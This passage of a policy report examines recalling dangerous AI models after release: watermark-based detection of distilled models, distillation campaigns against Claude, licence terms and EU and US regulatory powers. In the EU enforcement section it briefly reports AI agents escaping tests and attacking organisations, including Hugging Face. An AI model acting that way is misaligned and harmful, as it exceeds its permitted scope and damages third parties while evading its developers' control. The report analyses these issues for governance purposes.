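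Xu and colleagues tried to make the trace stronger without making the teacher worse. Ordinary green lists boost every green token equally, including words a student would rarely use. Their method instead sets the boost using a stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives a token probability $q$ and the green tokens a total probability $L$, the boost is proportional to $q(1-L)$ for a green token and $-qL$ for any other. A green token with a 40% probability under the stand-in therefore gets 400 times the boost of one with a 0.1% probability.

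On school maths, the method lowered the p-value from 0.09 with ordinary green lists to 0.01, with the teacher equally accurate under both. It also did better on conversation and code. A p-value of 0.01 might justify a closer look at one suspect, but among 10,000 unrelated models, about 100 would have p-values at least that low by chance.

### Testing a student by its answers

In a recall, the tester will often have neither the student's weights nor its training text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation that needs only the suspect's answers and the teacher's key.

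The tester asks the suspect 1,900 maths questions and keeps up to 512 tokens of each answer. The teacher answers a separate set of questions 1,000 times over, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used with customers. For each collection of answers, the tester calculates how the weights of a small reference model would have to change to make those answers more likely. After removing the changes that unmarked models also produce, the tester checks which key's change is most like the suspect's. If $b$ decoys match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is

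$$p=\frac{1+b}{1000}.$$

For an unrelated model, the real key is just one of 1,000 and has no reason to come first.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students of 24 kinds, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, for each version of the watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test identified 79% of the students when the watermark's choices depended on one preceding token, and 45% when they depended on three. The best earlier test, which counts favoured tokens, identified 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had learned little maths from the teacher, so they would matter less in a recall.

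Like a lineage test, this test would produce many false positives in a search of a whole platform. If 1,000 of Hugging Face's 441,895 text models were distilled from the recalled model, the test would find between 450 and 790 of them and wrongly flag about 440 others. It would also need up to about a million tokens of answers from each model, which takes much more computation than comparing weights.

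The tester also has to ask about the right subject. When Chang and colleagues tested students of maths on different subjects, with a false-positive rate of 1% and the easier watermark, they got these results:

| Questions used in the test | Students found |
|---|---:|
| Same collection of maths problems as the training | 100% |
| Another collection of competition maths | 74% |
| School maths | 14% |
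| Programming | 5% |
| General conversation | 1% |

A student model may refuse test questions about the dangerous ability, which is the obvious subject to test in a recall. If it answers them, the tester collects a great deal of dangerous text.

Detection also requires the teacher's text to make up much of the student's training data. With the harder watermark, the test detected over 90% of students when at least three quarters of their training examples were marked, but did no better than chance when 10% or less were.

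### What further training does to the trace

Students usually change after distillation, because their developers keep training them and other people quantise them. Chang and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation barely affected detection. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards for good answers, didn't reduce detection much either. With the harder watermark, the test still detected at least 93% of students afterwards, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

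Further fine-tuning on unmarked text did much more damage, cutting the detection rate for the same watermark from about 95% to 4% or less. A tester with the weights and the original training text could still identify at least 95% of the same students, so the trace remained in the weights. A regulator that can demand a suspect model's weights therefore has a far better chance of identifying it than one that can only query it, though the teacher's developer would also need to have kept the text.

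### Students of an open-weight model

Users of an open-weight model can bypass a watermark that is added by the software that picks tokens. A model distilled from an open-weight model therefore inherits a watermark only if the watermark is built into the original model's weights.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, designed such a watermark for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The developer secretly picks a few experts and trains them to favour green tokens. To test a text, it runs the text through its own copy of the model, works out where the secret experts would have been active, and checks for extra green tokens there.

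Te Lintelo and colleagues marked eight models and identified an average of 92.5% of their texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The marking lowered the models' scores on standard tests by 0.4%. After the researchers distilled a marked model into a student with no experts, they could still identify 79–81% of the student's texts. When they fine-tuned the marked model itself for 1,000 steps, the rate fell to 60–66%.

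As with Scharff and colleagues' watermark, these rates are for single texts, and collecting more texts would give a clearer answer.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

In *Recalling a hosted model*, hobbyists distilled models from Fable 5 using a few thousand examples. Companies have collected far more. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

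Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, and Chang and colleagues also cite Google's threat-intelligence group on the practice. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

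Anthropic identified the companies in its February report without testing their models. It used IP addresses, details of the requests, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. Account records can show who collected the answers and how many, which a watermark can't. But they don't show what the company did with the answers, or whether the answers made much difference to the finished model.

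DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so its own model could learn from the scores. A text watermark can't follow this kind of distillation, because the student writes all the text it learns from. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the scores instead. The grader secretly rewards certain harmless habits, such as one style of quotation mark in code or one way of solving a geometry problem. If an answer is good enough and shows the rewarded habit, the grader adds 5% of the scale to its score, and if the answer shows the opposite habit, it takes off 5%. On a scale of 100, an answer worth 80 would get 85 or 75.

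Training students with a single preference made the favoured habit 6 to 65 percentage points more common, depending on the student and the test. The full test detected all eight marked students and none of 40 unrelated models. These samples are small, so the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69% and a false-positive rate as high as 7%. The method also has a commercial drawback, because a company that marked its model this way would give slightly wrong scores to every honest customer who used the model as a grader.

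Developers can also try to stop distillers from collecting data. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers obtained by about 90–99%. After a 90% cut, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still yield about 15 million, nearly as many as the three campaigns in the February report combined.

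### Claude's watermark

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only the source of randomness. Someone with the key can tell that Claude was probably involved in writing a text, but not which customer asked for it or whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it.

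Anthropic presents the watermark only as a way to recognise text, but it could also identify student models. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on 50 student models trained on maths and identified 96% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Each choice the watermark made depended on the three preceding tokens. All the training text was watermarked, and none of the students had further training.

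The watermark is weaker on code because a program often needs one exact token, which leaves no choice of tokens in which to embed a mark. In the method behind TextSeal, an even choice between two tokens raises the expected score for the chosen token from 1 to 1.5. If the model gives one of them a 99% probability, the expected score is only about 1.05. The excess over 1 is then a tenth as large, so a detector needs roughly 100 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence. SynthID-Text also depends on there being a choice of tokens. Anthropic notes that comments in code still leave some room for a mark.

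Many distillers want code. MiniMax's campaign targeted programming and the use of software tools, which also make up most of the Fable 5 logs. A student model could learn a lot from such material while picking up little of the watermark.

The watermark could not have helped identify the student models that people trained on Fable 5's text in June. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists Fable 5 among the marked models, but text generated before a model had the watermark doesn't carry it. A test of Qwable-v1 would find no trace, just as it would for a model that had never learned from Claude. Anthropic could check whether the published logs were genuine by comparing them with its own records, if it still had them, but it would mostly have to rely on the maker's account of whether a student model had learned from those logs.

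If the same thing happened today, Hugging Face would do best to test the datasets for the watermark before testing the student models. Published logs carry the watermark at full strength, and the platform could remove a marked dataset before many people had trained on it. Hugging Face would need access to the detector, which Anthropic offers only in a private preview to groups such as regulators, police and independent researchers.

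### How much makes a student a derivative

Even a perfect detector would not settle how much a student has to learn from a teacher before a recall of the teacher should include it. Few people would want to recall the supposed Fable 5 student whose maker used five examples from Fable 5. The opposite extreme is a model whose maker built its main skills from millions of exchanges with the teacher.

A rule based on the share of training text would miss some of the most important cases. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report had 1,000 tokens, and one company included them all in the 16 trillion tokens it used to train a model. Claude's text would be 0.1% of the training data. But if the company used it in the final stage, where models learn to work through long tasks, it might account for much of what makes the model useful or dangerous.

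A rule based on the p-value would be no better, because the p-value measures how sure the tester is, not how much the student learned. Sander and colleagues got their tiny p-value from 2,352 solutions to maths problems. A student could also pick up marked text by accident, because developers who collect text from the web will train on Claude's writing without using Claude as more of it appears on websites. A sensitive test might eventually find a trace in many of their models, and a recall that treated every trace as proof of descent could cover models from much of the industry.

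It would be more useful to ask whether the student got the dangerous ability from the teacher. For a hobbyist's fine-tune, a tester can compare the student with the model it started from, as AnkitAI did. If only the student has the ability, the teacher's text is the likely source. Tracing the ability is much harder when a company trains its own models and distills from several teachers at once. Anthropic says that Zhipu (Z.AI) distilled hacking abilities from leading US models, and the US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

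A regulator could test each suspected student for the dangerous ability and judge it on the result, regardless of which model it was distilled from. Watermarks and account records would then help the regulator decide which models to test first. The regulator would need a separate case against each student, but it could also act against a model that had the same ability and no connection to the recalled one.

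## Whether a licence can oblige holders to stop

A developer that finds a copy or descendant of a recalled model still needs a way to make the holder stop using it. The most obvious is the licence, the terms on which the developer lets people use the weights. A licence could in principle oblige every user to stop on request. How close a real licence comes to this depends on whether the developer can end it when the user has done nothing wrong, whether the user must then delete the model, and whether the terms cover derivatives, including distilled models.

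### What the licences require

The research collaboration BigScience (2022) wrote a licence for open models, OpenRAIL-M, that contains something close to a recall clause. Clause 7 lets the developer restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" and requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". A developer could therefore publish a harmless replacement and ask everyone to switch.

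But the right to restrict covers only use that breaks the licence, and the developer can't remotely control a file on someone else's computer. The duty to use the latest version has no deadline, and users don't have to delete the old one. The duty needn't extend to derivatives either, because people who publish a fine-tune must pass on the list of forbidden uses but can otherwise choose their own terms. OpenRAIL++-M, a later variant, drops the duty to use the latest version, and so does the BigCode project's later variant, judging by the text in AboutCode's licence database. The explanatory page *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* acknowledges that restrictions on paper might not be enough to stop some misuse.

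Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks its terms. The licence also ends automatically for anyone who sues over a claim that Llama 4 infringes their intellectual property. A user who loses the licence must delete the "Llama Materials", which means Meta's own files and any portion of them. Fine-tunes belong to the people who made them, so it's unclear whether users must delete those too. Meta could argue that a fine-tune still contains most of Llama 4. For a distilled model, Meta asks only that its name begin with "Llama" if the maker distributes it. This would make distilled models from honest developers easier to find, but it doesn't stop anyone from using them.

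Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to Gemma models before Gemma 4, go furthest. If Google ends a user's licence, the user must delete Gemma and all "Model Derivatives" in their possession or control. These include any model trained on Gemma's outputs "to perform similarly to Gemma". That wording seems to exclude a model whose developer included some Gemma-written web pages in its training data by accident. However, Google can end the licence only if the user breaks it. A company that follows the terms and uses Gemma to answer questions about electricity bills, for example, could keep the model however dangerous it turned out to be.

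Google gave up even this much control in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that developers wanted clarity and freedom to build without "prescriptive terms of service". By then, people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. Gemma 4 is still the current generation, according to Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 is the basis for CellGemma, a model released in December that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

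The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. A user who sues over patents can lose the patent licence but not the copyright one. People who share the work must keep certain notices and include a copy of the licence, and they can set their own terms for their changes. A holder who keeps a dangerous model doesn't breach any of these terms.

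The MIT licence, which is only a few sentences long, lets anyone "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the work if they keep the notice. It has no termination clause, but it also doesn't contain the word "irrevocable". A developer could try to withdraw the licence, though a court might well side with users who had relied on it. Z.AI used this licence for GLM-5.3, its model for finding security flaws.

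| Licence | Can the developer end it without a breach? | Must users delete copies? | Do the terms reach derivatives? | Does it cover distilled models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | No | No | Forbidden uses only | Yes |
| Llama 4 | Only if the user sues over intellectual property | Yes, Meta's files, once the licence ends | Partly | Naming rule only |
| Gemma before version 4 | No | Yes, with all derivatives, once the licence ends | Yes | Yes |
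| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | No | No | Notices only | Not mentioned |
| MIT | No stated power | No | Notice only | Not mentioned |

So none of the five lets a developer end the licence because the model has turned out to be dangerous.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Open-source licences get their force from copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is usually illegal, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission and sue anyone who ignores them, including people the owner has never dealt with. If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, so the developer can't stop them by withdrawing it.

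US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025). The US Copyright Office protects only works that a human author has shaped. It compares prompting an AI to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the person instructing them an author. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar, because developers choose the data and methods but an automated process sets each weight. American copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights arguably do nothing except operate a model.

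Copyright protects compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that only a machine can read, so software companies can object that it should protect model weights too. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This difference seems real, but courts have not settled the point.

European courts have considered the related question of whether weights contain copies of other people's work. The UK High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image model was an "infringing copy", while a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised (The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* compares the two). The Munich court issued a preliminary ruling against the music generator Suno in July 2026. A commentary on that case, *Can Model Weights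 Become Infringing Copies?* (2026), warns companies to treat the model file itself as a possible copyright risk.

None of these rulings establishes that a developer owns its weights. If the Munich court is right, a songwriter whose lyrics are in a model might have a better claim than the developer against people who copy the model.

### Whom a contract binds

Without copyright, a developer can still rely on contract law, since a user who accepts a licence promises to follow it. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose Ana clicks "I accept", downloads a model and gives Ben a copy without the terms. The developer may have a claim against Ana for failing to pass on the terms, but Ben hasn't agreed to them.

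Google tries to close this gap by treating anyone who uses Gemma as having accepted its terms, wherever they got their copy. If Ben never saw the terms, a court might not agree that he accepted them.

Even a claim against Ana could fail in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, including when copyright doesn't protect the material. Courts disagree about how far this limits contracts. One appeals court rejected the lyrics site Genius's attempt to stop Google copying lyrics that Genius didn't own, while another enforced a contract's ban on commercial use of a database.

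Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce in court. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforced because they protect the public. A recall clause would fall between the two, because it aims to protect the public but also stops harmless uses of a file that the developer may not own.

Other laws give developers little more power to make holders stop. A developer that publishes weights has given everyone access, so using them isn't hacking, and the developer can hardly claim they are a trade secret. A company whose weights leaked, as Meta's LLaMA weights did, might have a better trade-secret case.

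Distillation from hosted models raises the same problem. The newsletter legallayer reports in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models. It argues that someone who accepts these terms and then hides a violation is more like a thief than someone taking apart a product they own. Henderson and Lemley are more sceptical, partly because AI companies train on other people's text and then try to stop others from training on theirs.

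Whoever is right about customers, someone who trains on logs from Hugging Face may never have agreed to the terms. For example, the FriendliAI page for the small Fable 5 student that AnkitAI tested against its base model lists the weights under Apache 2.0 and the two sets of training logs under AGPL-3.0 and MIT. The page also has a warning that the AI providers' terms may apply.

Henderson and Lemley found that some developers had suspended accounts to enforce their model terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. One reason may be that AI companies are defending their own use of scraped data. If they persuaded a court to enforce terms of use strictly, websites could use the same ruling against them.

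### Takedown notices

A developer can sometimes get a copy removed without a court deciding any of this. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can notify a hosting site that a page infringes its rights, and the site normally removes the page to protect itself from liability. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the site puts the page back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued. Even a doubtful copyright claim can keep a page offline for a couple of weeks, or much longer if the uploader doesn't object.

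Takedown notices can't reach copies that people share over BitTorrent, as Meta found after the LLaMA leak. They are also of little use against copies that the licence allows. The sender has to state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the copy, and can be liable for damages if it knowingly misrepresents the copy as infringing. Microsoft couldn't honestly have stated that belief about ordinary mirrors of WizardLM-2 or VibeVoice, because it had published those models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. If a mirror of an older Gemma model left out the required terms, Google could complain, but the uploader could fix the problem by adding them.

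### Terms that disappear along the way

Licence terms can also get lost as people build on a model. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 15% of the pairs, mostly from a more restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Models under Google's Gemma terms were at the restrictive end, and when their child models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither licence contains the use restrictions that Google requires people to pass on.

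Some licence changes in the data are harmless, such as replacing MIT with Apache 2.0. But Laufer and colleagues conclude that the pull towards openness is stronger than developers' fear of being sued. Apache 2.0 and MIT already account for more than 60% of the licences that people report on the platform, so most models with a stated licence have no deletion duty that a licence change could remove.

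Licence terms also disappear when programmers put models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a programmer built a model into an application, the programmer dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the result under permissive terms. Many of these may be honest mistakes. The researchers' prototype, which automatically checks almost 200 licence clauses, could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

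Software can't restore licence terms that nobody recorded. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training data through models to applications. In 91,067 of them (39%), a dataset or model with an unknown licence led to a product with a known one. The study advises rights holders who need others to comply to add contracts or gated access, since they can't count on licence labels being passed along.

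Even a careful user may struggle to tell which terms apply. NVIDIA lists five documents for one Gemma model it hosts: its own trial terms, its own model licence, Apache 2.0, Google's Gemma terms and Google's policy on prohibited uses.

### What a recall clause would need to say

A developer that wanted the power to recall its model would have to write it into the licence before release. In plain words, the clause might read:

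> We may recall this model if the independent panel named in this licence finds strong evidence that it makes mass-casualty attacks or major cyberattacks much easier. We may do so even if you have followed every term. Within 14 days of a recall notice, you must stop running and sharing the model and delete every copy you control. You must do the same with anything that you or others made from its weights, and with any model that you trained on its outputs to copy its abilities. The panel may let you keep a copy for defence or safety research. You must give us a working contact address and keep it current. Before you give anyone the model, or anything made from it, you must get them to accept this clause and register with us.

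The most important difference from existing licences is that the developer can act even if the holder has not breached the terms. The rule on distilled models borrows Google's idea of looking at the purpose of the training, so it does not cover accidental use of the model's text. The register would partly solve the problem of contacting recipients, because each would deal directly with the developer, but it would also add work and reduce privacy.

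The independent panel is there to reassure users, because without it a developer could declare an old model dangerous to make customers buy a new one. A narrow trigger might also help the clause survive legal reform. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

The clause would still make a model less attractive to businesses. A company that plans to run a product on a model for five years will prefer one that nobody can take away, and Google's move to Apache 2.0 suggests that developers feel this pressure. A developer also can't add the clause to copies already released under Apache 2.0. Google could put it in the licence for Gemma 5, but everyone with Gemma 4 would keep the rights they have.

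### Who would still keep a copy

The clause would work best on companies with lawyers and on the big hosting platforms. Even if its legal force were uncertain, it would give Hugging Face a straightforward reason to remove mirrors and known derivatives, because the developer would no longer permit anyone to share them. Most large companies would probably comply, if only to avoid bad publicity.

It would lose its grip as the model spread. As a rough illustration, suppose that 15% of people who make a derivative drop the clause, and that 35.5% of people who put a model into an application do the same. The share of applications that still carry the clause after five generations of derivatives is

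$$0.85^5 \times 0.645 \approx 0.29.$$

These rates come from studies of all kinds of licences, and not every change in Laufer and colleagues' data removed a restriction. People might also take more care with a clause about weapons, but they would have more reason to drop it because it is stricter than most. Most downloads are of models close to the original, so the calculation overstates how serious the loss is.

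Many holders would have got their copy from an individual. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models from unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, more than models from any single country's organisations. Someone who uploads a fine-tune as a hobby may not read the licence, let alone make each downloader agree to it. Those downloaders would then, like Ben, have a copy of the model without having promised to delete it.

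The clause would also not cover people who trained a student model on logs that someone else had published. If a student's maker had accepted the clause but denied using the developer's model, the developer would have to prove that the student was derived from it, which is hard to do for a distilled model.

A licence could be impossible to enforce in practice against holders abroad, even if they had signed it. Google's older Gemma terms send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California. If a user in another country ignored a Californian judgment, Google would have to persuade a court in that country to enforce it, and the user could keep running and sharing the model in the meantime. A person planning an attack already risks prison, so a lawsuit over a licence is unlikely to make them delete their copy.

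## Whether a regulator can compel a recall

Unlike a licence, a law can bind people who never agreed to it. But most of the powers that governments could use for a recall apply to the developer, who no longer controls the copies.

An imaginary case makes these powers easier to compare. A company in Singapore publishes an open-weight model that writes text and makes images. The model has 100 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Testers later find that it can plan and carry out attacks on power grids. By then there are 5,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. If they are a typical mix for the platform, about 2,070 are adapters, 1,860 are fine-tunes, 960 are quantised copies and 110 are merges.

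### How the EU could order a recall

The EU's AI Act explicitly provides for recalling a model. The power belongs to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. As passed in 2024, the Act applies to any provider that supplies such a model in the EU in the course of business, even from abroad or for free. The Singapore company is a provider, which the Act defines as a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name.

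The AI Office would normally start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls such talks a "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. The mildest of these powers, in Article 91, is to demand documents and information.

The AI Office can next evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so if the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the model's weights are open, the experts could download it.

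Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most advanced models, or from others with a similar impact. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a model falls into this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and that the Commission can add others. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so the Singapore model used about

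$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25},$$

which is just over the threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider meet its ordinary duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern, but the text sets no such condition for a recall. The Commission also doesn't have to hold a formal dialogue with the provider first. The text would therefore allow the Commission to act within days, although it would want good evidence in case the provider went to court.

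If the company offers during the dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by changing their behaviour.

A provider that ignores an Article 93 request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be over €9 billion. If the Singapore company has a turnover of €40 million, its fine could be more than a third of that. The company has a right to reply before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel,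 reduce or increase the fine. The Commission may struggle to collect anything if the company has no money or business in Europe.

The Commission can fine a provider for failing to carry out a measure only if the failure was intentional or negligent. The Act also defines a recall for AI systems but not for models. If a court borrowed the definition for systems, a recall would be any measure that aims to get copies returned or disabled. The provider could delete its own pages, write to every user it knows, ask Hugging Face for help, and argue that it had complied, even if all 5,000 derivatives were still online.

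### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received one. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility in response to particular incidents.

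The incidents were attacks by AI agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In early December it was still assessing their replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

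The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. This problem doesn't arise for a released open-weight model, because it is already on the market.

Speed would be a bigger problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so about five months will have passed before any formal investigation opens. In the earlier example, the model family that eventually reaches 1,000 derivatives had 18 after two months and would have 731 five months later. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models in these incidents were on their developers' own servers and the Commission might move faster if people were copying a dangerous file. But the AI Office has few staff. Christoph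 cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Who answers for a derivative

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, and the Commission could then send that person a separate request. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, the modification must lead to a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted in PYMNTS).

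As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for an original model that poses a systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for one that doesn't.

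Very few derivatives come close to the threshold. To reach it, someone fine-tuning all the weights of the Singapore model would have to use more than 6 trillion tokens. If each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that would take about 2.5 million chip-hours and cost about $5 million. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens uses a 600,000th of the threshold. Quantising or merging a model takes almost no training, so people who do either would practically never reach it.

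The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a fine-tune that uses little compute but removes a model's safeguards greatly changes its systemic risk. That seems right, but a hobbyist who uploads one for fun probably isn't supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act requires, and so wouldn't be a provider anyway.

The Singapore company is therefore the only provider for nearly all of the 5,000 derivatives, and it can't switch them off. The Commission doesn't treat different stages of a model's development as different models, so a request about the base model should at least cover a chat version that the company trained from it. If another company crossed the threshold, both companies might have duties.

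Distilled models fit even less well, because the guidelines' test would presumably compare a student model with the model it started from, not with its teacher. The Commission would need to bring a separate case against the student's developer.

National authorities can act against some AI *systems* built on a derivative. If a bank in Milan puts one of the fine-tunes into a risky product, the Italian authorities may be able to make the bank withdraw the product. They would have to find it first, and the order wouldn't affect the weights the bank downloaded.

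### Open-source models and the Code of Practice

The Act's exemption for open-source models would not protect the company from a recall. It covers only the duties to write technical documentation and share it with regulators and customers. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. The Commission acknowledges that safety measures may be harder to apply once such a model is public, and suggests that developers may need to deal with the risks before release.

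Some dangerous models may also fall outside the European Commission's power because they don't count as general-purpose. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A specialised model that designs proteins might not meet this test, even if it would be very useful to someone making a toxin.

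Developers can also promise in advance to recall a model. Providers of models with systemic risk can voluntarily sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks stop being acceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and assess it again. A signatory should therefore act without waiting for the Commission.

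Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta has not, according to Christoph. The Code suggests changing a model's licence as one way to restrict it, but a new licence would mainly affect future downloads.

### American export controls

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, but doesn't name the legal provision behind the order.

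The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through its Export Administration Regulations. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach military intelligence organisations in China, Russia or certain other countries. Reuters reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that Anthropic's models posed this risk, which fits that section. But a ban on access by every foreign national goes far beyond what the section covers.

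The order could apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in Chicago, this counts as an export to that person's country. It is unclear whether using a hosted model releases any technology, since the user sees the answers but never receives the weights. In 2009 the department advised that renting out computing power is not in itself an export.

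People who download an open-weight model clearly receive the weights. But the regulations don't apply to "published" technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. So export controls apply more clearly when a developer sends unpublished weights abroad than in either of the situations where a recall is most likely.

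The department took the same approach when it wrote its first controls on model weights. In January 2025 it proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it excluded all published weights because it thought their benefits outweighed their risks. Four months later it announced that it would abandon the rule.

The government could narrow the exclusion, as it has before. Since 2020 the regulations have covered certain files for making guns on a 3D printer even after someone posts them online, a change that followed the long dispute over the Liberator pistol. A similar exception for dangerous model weights would face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. Developers might find it harder to argue that weights are speech, because no human wrote them.

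Even without the exclusion, export controls would be an odd way to deal with the Singapore model. They could stop Hugging Face from sending foreigners copies from American servers, but Americans could still download the model, and foreigners could get it from a server in another country.

A different power covers foreign technology coming into the United States. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software there, and from providing updates after September. People who already had the software could legally keep using it, so this was a withdrawal rather than a recall. Before the deadline, Kaspersky used an update to replace its product with another company's on many customers' computers. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it has no way to push updates to its users' computers.

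### California's SB 1047

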